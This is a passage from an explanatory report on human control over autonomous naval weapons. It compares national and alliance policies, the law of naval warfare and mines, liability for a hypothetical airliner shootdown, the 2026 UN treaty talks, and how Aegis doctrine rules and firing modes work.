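
A ship's automatic gun would probably be permitted because, although it can fire without a further order, it can't rewrite its own rules. A sea mine doesn't count even as a SALIA, because the committee treats it as a simple mechanism that detects a ship and explodes.

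The result depends heavily on how a SALA is defined. The committee quotes a broader definition from a parliamentary report of July 2020, which describes a SALA as a weapon that chooses and engages a target without human intervention in a changing environment. An automatic gun at sea might well fit that definition. The same report to the Assemblée nationale found that the forces saw no operational interest in a fully autonomous weapon, because every lethal system has to fit into a chain of command. If the forces had the narrow definition in mind, giving up SALAs barely restricts the French navy.

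The committee concedes that the distinction between a SALIA and a SALA is hard to maintain, because a weapon that exceeded its limits might, in exceptional cases, give a commander a welcome advantage. It therefore wants technical or organisational guarantees to keep a SALIA from becoming a SALA, rather than rely on users to behave well.

A later opinion from the same committee, the *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, covers military AI in general. It links human decisions to context, including how hostile the surroundings are. It recommends that commanders be able to vary how much software does by itself, and that training help people notice when an AI function has degraded and take over from it.

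One of its examples is software for underwater warfare that sorts large amounts of sound so that acoustic specialists, nicknamed "golden ears", listen only to the signals that deserve their attention. The software doesn't fire weapons, but a sound it wrongly discards may never reach a person.

Neither opinion binds the navy. The ministry responded to the 2021 text by promising to study it and by condemning fully autonomous weapons, according to ActuIA's *Intégration de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux*. *Amendement n° DN549* (Chatelain and Bayou, 2023) would have added a sentence to the report annexed to the military spending law, stating that new drone capabilities always remain under human oversight, but the two deputies withdrew it.

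### Australia and the problem of borrowed systems

Australia's defence department published an AI policy in March 2026 that requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and "proportionate controls". A contributor to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, argues that commanders still lack an operational standard for acting on a machine's recommendation.

The contributor imagines a commander with 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's software has recommended. The commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own. The contributor claims that in practice Australians follow whichever standard the partner has built into the tool. The article bases this claim on experience and cites no records. The example is a strike run from a joint headquarters, but the question also arises aboard Australia's Aegis destroyers.

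Legal review is another safeguard. Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence*, report that Australia commits to reviewing every new weapon so that its forces use it within acceptable "systems of control". The contributor to The Cove points out that lawyers have not settled whether a targeting program needs another review when its maker updates or retrains the underlying model. A navy could therefore go to sea with a version of the program that was never reviewed. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* cites a general principle that human oversight of AI should be possible, but the principle does not specify when anyone must exercise that oversight.

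Some researchers in Australia would replace the idea of control with that of command. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them closely. Under their proposal, a commander would state an intent, set a risk threshold and let the machine act within it. This is close to command by negation and relies on the same shared understanding. They concede that a machine's ability to meet several principles of this kind of command depends on the context.

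### NATO, Germany and the Netherlands

In October 2021, the NATO allies adopted principles of responsible use that call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, as quoted in The Cove. The principles also call for people to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They are political commitments, and each ally decides how to carry them out.

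NATO's definition of autonomy, as quoted in JSP 936, may exclude some of a ship's most important weapons. It defines autonomy as a system's ability to deal with uncertain situations by putting together and choosing between courses of action, using an understanding of the context. A gun that fires at anything faster than a set speed on a set bearing hardly meets this definition.

Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely outside human control. It was a promise by the parties then in government, and it set no test for weapons under partial human control.

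The Dutch government adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" after two of its advisory bodies recommended it in 2015. The two bodies defined an autonomous weapon as one that finds targets matching preset criteria after a person has decided to deploy it, and that nobody can stop once the attack has begun. That definition excludes a ship's gun with a working off switch but includes some homing missiles. The advisers thought people exercise control in a "wider loop", by choosing the kind of target, the weapon and the place before launch. The British idea of control through parameters is much the same.

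### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 on using AI in the research and development of equipment. They classify projects as high or low risk according to how much AI influences a weapon's destructive power. High-risk projects must pass a legal and policy review as well as a technical one, and a fully autonomous lethal weapon with no human involvement would fail. The guidelines apply to engineers designing new equipment, so they are of little use to a captain deciding when to switch on an automatic gun already aboard.

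South Korea's clearest public commitment is the "Blueprint for Action", which about 60 states endorsed at a summit on military AI that it hosted in Seoul in September 2024. The blueprint is not legally binding. It calls for appropriate human involvement, including human judgement and control over the use of force. No public South Korean order is known to apply this to warships.

India's armed forces launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Human control over firing is not one of them, so a system could do well in the evaluation even if nobody had decided who gives the order to fire.

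### China's five conditions

In April 2018 China told the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that it supported a ban on their use. Its working paper for those talks defined the weapons so narrowly that the ban would touch very little. The paper lists five characteristics:

- Lethality means that the device carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- Autonomy means an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
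- "Impossibility for termination" means that nobody can stop the device once it has started.
- Indiscriminate effect means that it kills and maims whatever the conditions, setting or target.
- Evolution means that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon apparently has to meet all five of China's criteria. Hepworth and colleagues call these criteria technologically and logically implausible, and it is hard to see why any navy would want a weapon that met them.

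A close-in gun in automatic mode is lethal and needs no order for each shot, but the crew can switch it off, its settings limit what it can target, and it doesn't learn. An anti-ship missile may be impossible to recall, but a person launched it and its seeker looks for ships. An armed uncrewed boat that searches for its own targets would fall outside the definition if it had a working stop command or if its software stayed the same throughout the mission.

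An old-fashioned contact mine comes closest to meeting the definition. Once sailors have laid it, it kills without human intervention, they usually can't stop it, and it doesn't distinguish a warship from a ferry. It falls outside the definition because it doesn't learn. Mines are also outside Directive 3000.09 and the French committee's categories, so these policies on autonomy all leave out the naval weapon with the least human control at the moment of firing, although older legal rules do cover it.

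In 2022 China refined its position, calling weapons with the five characteristics unacceptable and others acceptable if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. A missile with no communications link fits neither category. It isn't unacceptable, because it doesn't learn, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it after launch. A navy that followed the "acceptable" standard literally would have to give up many weapons that every large fleet carries, including China's.

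### What Chinese military writing adds

Official Chinese texts on human control are mostly diplomatic. A December 2021 position paper on military AI called on states to keep weapons under human control and ensure that people can halt them. The orders that bind Chinese officers include a trial outline on joint operations, issued in 2020 by the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The commission has not published the text, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers automatic fire at sea.

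Individual authors write more freely and disagree with one another. Zeng Yi, an executive at the state arms maker Norinco, told a 2018 defence forum in Beijing that people would not fight on future battlefields. His industry has a commercial interest in that prediction because it sells the machines. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2017 to 2022 and found considerable doubt about whether AI was trustworthy enough for war, along with worries about poor data and vulnerable networks. This distrust might lead officers to keep people in the loop, but it could equally lead engineers to look for better software. The articles show what Chinese specialists discuss but can't establish how crews set the guns on a Chinese destroyer.

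### Russia's insistence on national discretion

Russia accepts human control as an important limit on autonomous weapons. In papers for the United Nations talks, it has argued that each state should choose how to exercise that control, and that direct control by an operator is not required. In its view, limits on targets, area and operating time could also count as control. Russia has defined lethal autonomous weapons as uncrewed technical means other than ordnance, which seems to exclude missiles, torpedoes and mines.

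Under this position, Russia alone would judge whether an automatic gun on one of its frigates is under enough human control. The British position is closer to Russia's than the diplomacy suggests, because the UK also decides for itself how much human control suits the context. However, the UK has published internal duties, named the offices that must approve a weapon and promised annual assurance statements. A parliamentary committee can ask whether officials have done these things, while Russia has offered nothing similar for anyone to check.

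### Israel, Turkey and Ukraine

Israel's clearest recent statement is about targeting software used on land. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the military relied heavily on a system called Lavender to produce targets in Gaza. Some officers reportedly approved a recommendation after about 20 seconds. According to The Cove, the military replied that its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and rejected the published figures. The statement sets no minimum time or standard for that analysis, so a 20-second check would be consistent with it.

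No comparable public rule is known for the navies of Turkey or Ukraine, though both countries build armed uncrewed vessels.

### The texts side by side

Quotation marks in the table show exact wording. The other entries in that column are summaries.

| Document and date | Operative words | Binding? | Is ship self-defence exempt? | Who issued it, and for whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Yes, inside the Pentagon | From senior review, if supervised | Whole department |
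| UK Ministry of Defence, policy statement, 2022 | "context-appropriate human involvement" | Policy, not law | No, but control through settings can be enough | Whole ministry |
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936, 2024 | "meaningful human control exercised through context-appropriate human involvement" | Yes for staff, with room for tailoring | No, but fixed-rule weapons may fall outside it | Whole ministry |
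| Comité d'éthique de la défense, 2021 | "dans un espace-temps limité et sous conditions" (in a limited area and time, with conditions) | No, advisory | No, but it probably counts as a permitted SALIA | Advisory committee, for all the armed forces |
| Australian AI policy, March 2026 | "proportionate controls" | Departmental policy | None known | Whole department |
| NATO principles, 2021 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Political commitment | Not mentioned | Alliance |
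| German coalition agreement, 2021 | Rejects lethal autonomous weapons completely outside human control | Political commitment | Not mentioned | Government |
| Dutch position, after the 2015 advice | "meaningful human control" | Government policy | A gun that a person can stop is outside the definition | Government |
| Japanese guidelines, June 2025 | No fully autonomous lethal weapon without human involvement | Ministry guidelines | None known | Whole ministry, for development |
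| Seoul Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Appropriate human involvement | No | None known | About 60 states |
| Indian framework, October 2024 | Reliability, safety, transparency, fairness, privacy | Evaluation framework | None known | All the armed forces |
| Chinese working paper, 2018 | "impossibility for termination", with four other conditions | No | It escapes the definition | Government |
| Russian papers for the UN talks | Each state chooses its forms of control | No | Left to each state | Government |

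None of these documents comes from a navy. Most navies publish no rule of their own on human control over machine-speed decisions. They apply general policy through weapon settings, rules of engagement and captains' orders, which they keep secret because an enemy who knew the speed and height at which a ship fires automatically could fly just outside those limits. But this secrecy also hides how many wrong engagements a navy is prepared to accept.

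Similar wording can also permit quite different practices. Suppose two frigates set their close-in guns to fire at anything approaching above a certain speed. On one, the gun waits three seconds so that a sailor can stop it. On the other, it fires at once because the captain expects supersonic missiles. Each captain could call the human involvement appropriate to the context. The first accepts a greater risk of firing too late, and the second accepts a greater risk of shooting down a friendly jet. The British, NATO and Australian wording doesn't specify which risk to prefer.

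The differences between the texts are clearer when a supervised gun on an uncrewed escort loses its radio link. The gun would fall outside the American exemption. Under the British statement, parameters that people set before the escort sailed might be enough. The French committee would ask whether a commander had assessed the situation and limited the mission in area and time, and whether the escort could still report. On the Dutch view, the decision to send the escort could itself count as exercising meaningful human control.

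## What the law requires and who answers for a wrong shot

Modern policies on autonomy leave out mines, but a treaty has restricted them since 1907. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines broke loose and drifted into shipping lanes. China told the peace conference at The Hague that the mines had killed 500 to 600 of its people. The conference responded with Hague Convention VIII, one of the first treaties to deal with a weapon that stays dangerous after its user has lost control of it.

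### A one-hour limit on lost control

Article 1, which the US State Department reproduces in its historical papers, forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless at most an hour after "the person who laid them ceases to control them". It also bans anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes that do not become harmless once they have missed.

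None of this requires a person to approve the explosion. An anchored mine may wait for months and sink whatever touches it, as long as it stays where the navy put it. The drafters accepted a weapon that fires without human approval if its position was known, because a navy can then warn shipping and later clear the mines. They set a time limit for drifting mines.

The treaty covers only contact mines. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, points out that this effectively excludes influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field, sound or pressure. Torpedoes in 1907 ran roughly straight and either hit or missed, but a homing torpedo that passes its target can turn round, search again and find another ship. The treaty doesn't settle whether such a torpedo has "missed" while it is still searching.

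The convention applies only if every state in the war has joined it. Russia is not among the signatories listed in the American proclamation of the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). According to the same history, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, but it has influenced customary law. Customary law consists of rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty and that bind them without a treaty.

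No treaty sets a similar time limit for an armed uncrewed boat that loses its radio link. The closest argument for one comes from Sparrow and Lucas (2016), who compare armed UUVs to naval mines in *When Robots Rule the Waves?* and ask what an autonomous torpedo is "but a 'swimming' mine". If they are right, a vessel that nobody controls should disarm itself within a fixed time. A navy could reply that its boat, unlike a drifting mine, can tell a warship from a ferry, but it would have to show that the boat does so reliably.

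### Distinction, proportionality and precautions at sea

Two manuals are the usual guides to the wider law of naval warfare. Lawyers and naval officers completed the San Remo Manual in 1994. Scholars from several countries wrote the Newport Manual, which the US Naval War College published in 2023. Neither binds any state, but navies and courts use such manuals as evidence of what the law is. The San Remo Manual extends the one-hour rule to all free-floating mines, whatever sets them off, and requires torpedoes to sink or become harmless at the end of their run.

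Distinction means attacking only military objectives. Both manuals treat enemy warships as military objectives by status. A merchant ship becomes one if, for instance, it carries enemy troops or sails in an enemy convoy. Civil airliners on ordinary service are protected.

Distinguishing lawful targets can be easier for software at sea than on land, because there are fewer kinds of object to recognise. Sparrow and Lucas note that virtually no legitimate commercial traffic travels under the surface. They still think distinction is a profound challenge in some cases. A neutral frigate may be the same class as an enemy one, and a warship that has surrendered may look much the same on radar as it did before.

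Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A captain might lawfully fire at an incoming missile even though debris could hit a fishing boat, because the missile could kill hundreds of his crew. Software can estimate where debris will fall, but someone has to decide beforehand how much risk to the fishing boat is acceptable. If a crew mistakes an airliner for a fighter, the rules on distinction and precautions apply instead of proportionality, because the airliner is then the target of the attack.

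The duty to take precautions affects automatic fire most. Under the San Remo Manual, those who "plan, decide upon or execute an attack" must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. The manual also says commanders should know the routes and flight plans of civil aircraft near their ships. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires "all reasonable precautions" at sea. The Red Cross commentary on the protocol treats this as slightly less demanding than "all feasible" precautions.

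These duties fall on people, so a crew using automatic fire must carry them out when it chooses the settings, and must keep checking that the settings still suit the traffic around the ship. The law makes no exception for self-defence, since the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence". A weapon exempt from the Pentagon's senior review is therefore still subject to the law on precautions.

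### Can a vessel without a crew be a warship?

In wartime, only warships and military aircraft may exercise belligerent rights at sea, which include attacking enemy ships and stopping neutral ones to search them. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that:

- belongs to a state's armed forces
- carries marks showing its nationality
- is under the command of a commissioned officer whose name is on the service list
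- has a crew under regular armed forces discipline.

Most of this definition comes from another Hague treaty of 1907, on merchant ships converted for war. Governments wanted to stop privateers (privately owned ships licensed to attack enemy trade) from returning under another name. The definition therefore ensures accountability by giving every warship a named officer whom the state can order, investigate and punish.

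An uncrewed vessel can easily meet the first two conditions. Those who think it can meet all four argue that the definition does not say where the commander and crew must be. An officer ashore can command a boat by radio, and the sailors at the consoles are under discipline. Opponents answer that the treaty's phrase "manned by a crew" ordinarily means people aboard. The first argument is reasonably strong for a remotely steered boat but much weaker for one that operates for a month without a link, because an officer whose name is on a list but who cannot give orders is hardly in command.

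States are moving towards treating uncrewed craft as ships or vessels. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, compare Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. All five treat uncrewed craft this way at least sometimes, and Britain registered 23 of them as vessels in 2021. The US Navy's legal handbook describes them as able to "operate independently as a ship". Fletcher and colleagues conclude that states do not yet agree enough to establish a rule of customary law, and they find no clear international ruling that a remote operator counts as a ship's master.

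A vessel can also be a ship without being a warship. A government survey boat, for example, has sovereign immunity, which means other states may not seize or search it in peacetime, but it may not attack anyone because it is not a warship.

Another option is to call the vessel a weapon. A destroyer that launches an armed boat would then be exercising its own belligerent rights, as it does when it fires a torpedo, and the destroyer's captain would be the obvious person to answer for the result. This works less well for a boat that leaves from a beach. A boat classed as a weapon would also have a poor claim to a ship's navigation rights, including innocent passage through another state's coastal waters.

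Ship status also brings duties to keep a proper lookout and help people in distress. Fletcher and colleagues expect courts to hold a remote operator or an autonomous vessel to the same standard as a sailor on lookout, and they quote a precedent saying that "overreliance on technology" is not good seamanship. An officer who trusted a boat's cameras too much could therefore be at fault before the boat fired at anything.

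### An airliner shot down in automatic mode

Suppose a frigate is escorting tankers through a strait in wartime. It has come under missile attack from the north twice since dawn. The captain sets the combat management system to fire automatically in that sector at anything that closes faster than 200 m/s, flies below 500 m and fails to answer an IFF challenge. He has checked the airline timetable and found a two-hour gap between flights.

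A neutral country's airliner takes off 40 minutes late, which puts it inside the gap. Its transponder has failed. It is flying at 8,000 m, but the frigate's screen shows it at 150 m because a fault in the latest software update gave its track the wrong height when merging readings from two radars. The navy tested the update and missed the fault. A sailor has 12 seconds to stop the launch but doesn't, and 180 people die.

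**State responsibility** is the best route for the families and their government. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state answers for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is easy here because the captain and the sailor belong to the armed forces and they used the software.

The breach is harder to prove, because the law of war does not forbid every mistaken attack. The frigate's government would say that the captain checked the timetable and that the screen showed something flying like a missile. The airline's government would ask why nobody aboard was in contact with air traffic control, and could also point to the failed test. The captain's check, the sailor's inaction and the testers' oversight all count as the state's conduct, so the state cannot avoid responsibility by dividing the blame among them.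 In peacetime the frigate's state would have a weaker case, since the main treaty on civil aviation requires states not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

The International Court of Justice can hear a state's claim, however strong, only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there over Iran Air 655, the airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. The two governments settled in 1996 before any judgment, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

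The captain is almost certainly not **criminally liable**. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, but the captain thought he was defending against missiles. Some tribunals have accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk, but a captain who has checked the timetable is not obviously reckless. Under a separate rule, command responsibility, commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented or punished, but neither the software nor a sailor who reacted too slowly has committed a crime. In any case, the United States, China, Russia and India have not joined the court.

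**Service discipline** has a lower threshold. American and British military law both punish negligence in performing a duty, and a navy can remove a captain from command without proving any offence. Under US Navy Regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship is "absolute", and delegating a task does not end it. An investigator could ask whether the captain should have looked for late departures or reviewed the settings every half hour. The case against the sailor is weak unless the navy had trained him to recognise a wrong height in 12 seconds. Discipline depends on the navy's willingness to investigate itself, and an investigation may cover only the frigate's crew and miss the officers ashore who accepted the faulty update.

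American law strongly protects **the maker**, even though the fault was in its software. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. Relatives of those killed on Iran Air 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build Aegis. An appeals court rejected all their claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. Other countries' courts might be more open to such claims. An individual programmer would face prosecution only in an extreme case, such as deliberately planting the fault.

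Small changes to the story alter these results:

| Changed fact | State | Criminal law | Service discipline | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The captain knew the airliner was late and left the system on automatic | Breach is much easier to prove | Possible for the captain, if the court accepts recklessness | Strong case against the captain | No change |
| The sailor heard the pilot on the radio and had a minute to act | Breach is easier to prove | Possible for the sailor, if he understood what he heard | Strong case against the sailor | No change |
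| The maker knew of the fault and hid it | Still the main route for the families | Possible for the maker's staff | Weaker case against the crew | The 1988 defence fails, but the bar on combat claims may remain |
| The software had learned its own firing criteria at sea | Attribution is unchanged | Harder still | Depends on whether the captain should have switched it on | A defect is hard to define or prove |

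### The responsibility gap

Philosophers see a "responsibility gap" in the last row of the table. Andreas Matthias used the term in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007 in *Killer Robots*. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target, and they cannot control what it learns later. The commander gave an order, but the more the weapon decides for itself, the less his order determines what it attacks. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong, because a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths.

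The usual reply is that the officer who activates the weapon answers for a wrong shot, because he knows the weapon may err, chooses when and where to use it, and could leave it switched off. Navies already apply this principle. A captain who is asleep when his ship runs aground still answers for the grounding, because he chose and supervised the officer of the watch.

This reply is convincing for the frigate, because its firing rules were fixed and the captain could read them and compare them with the traffic. It is less convincing when the officer could not have known what he was switching on. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a system that others designed and he barely controlled. Punishing him would formally fill the gap in accountability but give the designers and testers little reason to do better.

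Part of the dispute comes from treating two kinds of responsibility as one. An officer can have a duty to explain what happened and accept the loss of his command even when he was not at fault, whereas criminal punishment requires fault. A navy can always assign the duty to answer for a mission by naming an officer beforehand. Criminal responsibility is harder to assign. Better records would help, but sometimes many people each make a small mistake and none of them is guilty of much. To address this, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons without anyone having to prove that an individual was at fault.

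### Where the treaty talks stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Netherlands chaired the work and revised a draft from session to session.

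On 5 September 2026 the group agreed a final text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what governments cut from the draft and names Russia and the United States among those that insisted on weakening it.

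Two of these cuts matter for a case like the frigate's. The text no longer refers to traceability or explainability, and an investigator would need both to find out why the system fired. It also now covers only the law of war, rather than international law as a whole, so a treaty based on it might not cover a ship that shot down an airliner during a peacetime patrol.

The review conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November, had to decide what to do with this text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules against machines that kill without human control or accountability, but the proposal failed, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument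 on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

The parties instead gave the experts two more years. The conference president told reporters that the group will "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (AP gives the verb as "elaborate"). The group may recommend whether the result should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of "a clear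 and immediate negotiation mandate".

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A close-in gun with fixed settings, a clear sector and a sailor watching would probably be restricted rather than banned. An armed boat that kept learning during its mission would be more likely to be banned. The conference settled neither case, and for now no new treaty rule on autonomous weapons applies to warships.

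Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the convention, where no single government could block a text. Supporters could then finish a treaty without the United States or Russia. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so the American and Russian fleets would still be free to set their own rules.

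## What shipboard weapons can do without a human order

No treaty settles how much a warship's weapons may do by themselves, so it depends on which functions engineers automated and which of those the crew switches on. Aegis is the best documented example. It first went to sea aboard USS Ticonderoga in 1983, and at least six navies now use it. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* describes it as a total weapon system "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets while searching for others and guiding missiles.

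### How a crew loads the rules

According to Defense Media Network, one Aegis computer maintains a picture of everything around the ship, and a second, the command and decision computer, applies the crew's rules to it. Some rules are routine, such as one that filters out slow-flying seabirds so they don't overload the system. A third computer feeds simulated pictures to the other two for training.

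The rules that can lead to a shot are called doctrine statements. Each one is an if-then rule about tracks, the contacts that the radar is following. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a paper by a US Navy commander at the Naval War College, lists what a statement can test:

- position, meaning range, bearing and height
- movement, including speed, course, whether the track is approaching and how close it will pass
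- identity and the reply to an IFF challenge
- category, meaning air, surface or underwater.

Before the ship sails, the crew obtains the characteristics of the weapons it is likely to meet and writes statements, some general and some for particular threats. It can also use statements to concentrate the radar on certain sectors. The crew should update the statements when the ship moves to another region, because a speed that suggests a missile off one coast may be typical of ordinary traffic off another.

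When a ship arrives in a new area, its crew runs Aegis for a while with the radar on and the doctrine active but the weapons off (Scharre 2018, *Army of None*). The crew can then see which real tracks would have triggered a response. But this check covers only the traffic that happens to be there, usually in peacetime, and aircraft and ships behave differently in battle.

Several statements are usually active at once, which makes their combined effect harder to predict. For example, one statement might protect everything in a corridor for returning aircraft while another engages everything fast and low. A fast, low missile flying down the corridor meets both conditions, so the crew needs to know beforehand which statement takes priority. Operators Montgomery interviewed didn't fully trust Aegis to fire under supervision alone, partly because they didn't clearly understand how the statements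 interact. Scharre points out that adding rules covers more situations but makes the whole set harder to understand.

Software might catch some of these conflicts. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* is a project on writing mission orders for uncrewed vessels so that a computer can check their form and meaning in advance. The researchers have demonstrated the idea in simulation. Such a check could find contradictory rules, but not a radar fault that gives a track the wrong height.

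Real doctrine statements are secret, but an American specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires the manuals to explain how crews insert doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". A crew can therefore change what its ship will shoot at without changing the hardware.

### One rule and three tracks

This invented statement, written in plain words, shows how the matching works: "If an air track is on a bearing between 040° and 100°, is within 25 km, is below 300 m, is approaching faster than 250 m/s, will pass within 2 km of the ship and has not answered an IFF challenge, engage it."

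Three tracks then appear in that sector: an anti-ship missile, an airliner at cruising altitude, and a friendly jet flying home low with a broken transponder.

| Condition | Missile | Airliner | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing 040° to 100° | 070°, yes | 065°, yes | 080°, yes |
| Within 25 km | 22 km, yes | 24 km, yes | 20 km, yes |
| Below 300 m | 10 m, yes | 9,000 m, no | 150 m, yes |
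| Approaching faster than 250 m/s | 300 m/s, yes | 230 m/s, no | 259 m/s, yes |
| Will pass within 2 km | 0 km, yes | 6 km, no | 1.5 km, yes |
| No IFF reply | None, yes | Replies, no | None, yes |
| Result | Match | No match | Match |

The statement works as intended on the missile. It also spares the airliner, which four conditions protect, because the airliner's values fall outside the limits. The software hasn't recognised it as an airliner.

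That protection depends on which threat the crew is guarding against. Some attack drones fly at only about 50 m/s, so a statement meant to catch them would need a much lower minimum speed. An airliner coming in to land at 70 m/s would then meet the speed criterion, and on a coastal approach it might meet the height criterion too. The crew would be relying on the airliner's course and transponder to rule it out.

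The friendly jet meets every condition. One of them is very close to the limit, because the distance at which a track will pass the ship is:

passing distance = range × sin(angle between its course and the direct line to the ship)

The jet is 20 km away and its course is 4.3 degrees off the direction of the ship, so it will pass 1.5 km from the ship. If it turned another two degrees away, it would pass at 2.2 km and no longer match. A small turn by the pilot or a small error in the measured course would change the result.

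The crew could raise the speed limit to 280 m/s, which would spare the jet and still catch this missile, but a missile flying at 270 m/s would get through. It could exclude any track already labelled friendly, which helps only if the label is right and arrives in time. It could also give returning pilots a corridor and exclude that corridor from the statement, but an attacker could use it too. Each change would prevent some wrong engagements but cause some missed ones, and the crew chooses that balance when it writes the rule.

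### What a person must do in each mode

How Aegis responds to a match depends on its mode. Public accounts commonly describe four modes, from Manual to Auto-Special. The "SM" in the third mode's name stands for Standard Missile, the family of interceptors that Aegis ships fire.

| Mode | What a person must do to fire | What a person must do to prevent the shot | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
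| Manual | Choose the track and order the engagement | Give no order | No shot |
| Semi-automatic | Make the final decision after software has done part of the work | Give no order | No shot |
| Auto SM | Take a positive action after software has prepared most of the engagement | Take no action | No shot |
| Auto-Special | Nothing more, once the statement is active and the launcher enabled | Cancel the engagement or disable the launcher | The ship fires |

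In the first three modes, a human is in the loop, although the person does less of the work in each successive mode. In Auto-Special, the person is on the loop. An operator who is distracted, confused or overwhelmed is likely to miss a real attacker in the first three modes, but to let a wrong engagement go ahead in Auto-Special.

In Auto SM, the ship does not fire on the friendly jet until the officer approves the engagement. He may approve it, particularly if he has come to trust the software's proposals, but the pilot survives if he hesitates. In Auto-Special, the ship fires unless he intervenes, so the same hesitation kills the pilot. If the ship fires when the jet is 20 km away, an interceptor flying at 900 m/s closes on it at about 1,160 m/s and reaches it in about 17 seconds.

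Whether the crew can save the pilot during those 17 seconds depends partly on the missile. The usual type of SM-2 homes on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target, so the crew may be able to make it miss by cutting off the beam. An SM-6 has its own radar transmitter and can hit the target without the ship's beam.

The Fire Inhibit Switch is a physical safeguard separate from the modes. A sailor turns its key to enable or disable the ship's vertical missile launcher. According to Montgomery, the key can keep missiles in their cells even if the software is ready to launch them. This makes the switch a stronger safeguard than a line in a doctrine statement, because it doesn't depend on the software being right about the target. But a crew that wants an automatic response has to enable the launcher beforehand, and the switch can then prevent a launch only if someone reaches the key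 in time.

Sources differ on the names of the Aegis modes. Brookings' *In the Loop* lists Semi-Automatic, Automatic Special, Automatic and Casualty. In Automatic Special, people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. In Casualty, the system does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit. The two lists may describe different versions of Aegis, or one may be wrong. Both include a mode that needs no order for each shot. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* also describes such a mode on Australia's Aegis destroyers.

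### Why American crews keep a person before the shot

The US Navy has this automatic capability but, according to Montgomery, did not normally use it in 2019. She writes that surface doctrine and practice put a deliberate human step before every engagement, both in the doctrine statements and through the Fire Inhibit Switch. Her paper gives her own views and relies partly on interviews with Aegis operators. It predates the Red Sea fighting, so it isn't evidence of how ships operated there.

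The operators gave two reasons. They regarded a decision to kill as part of the commanding officer's job, even though he can delegate other duties. They also distrusted Aegis because its rules were hard to follow and its radar can show false contacts or miss real ones. The radar's error rate is classified, so outsiders cannot judge how far this distrust is justified.

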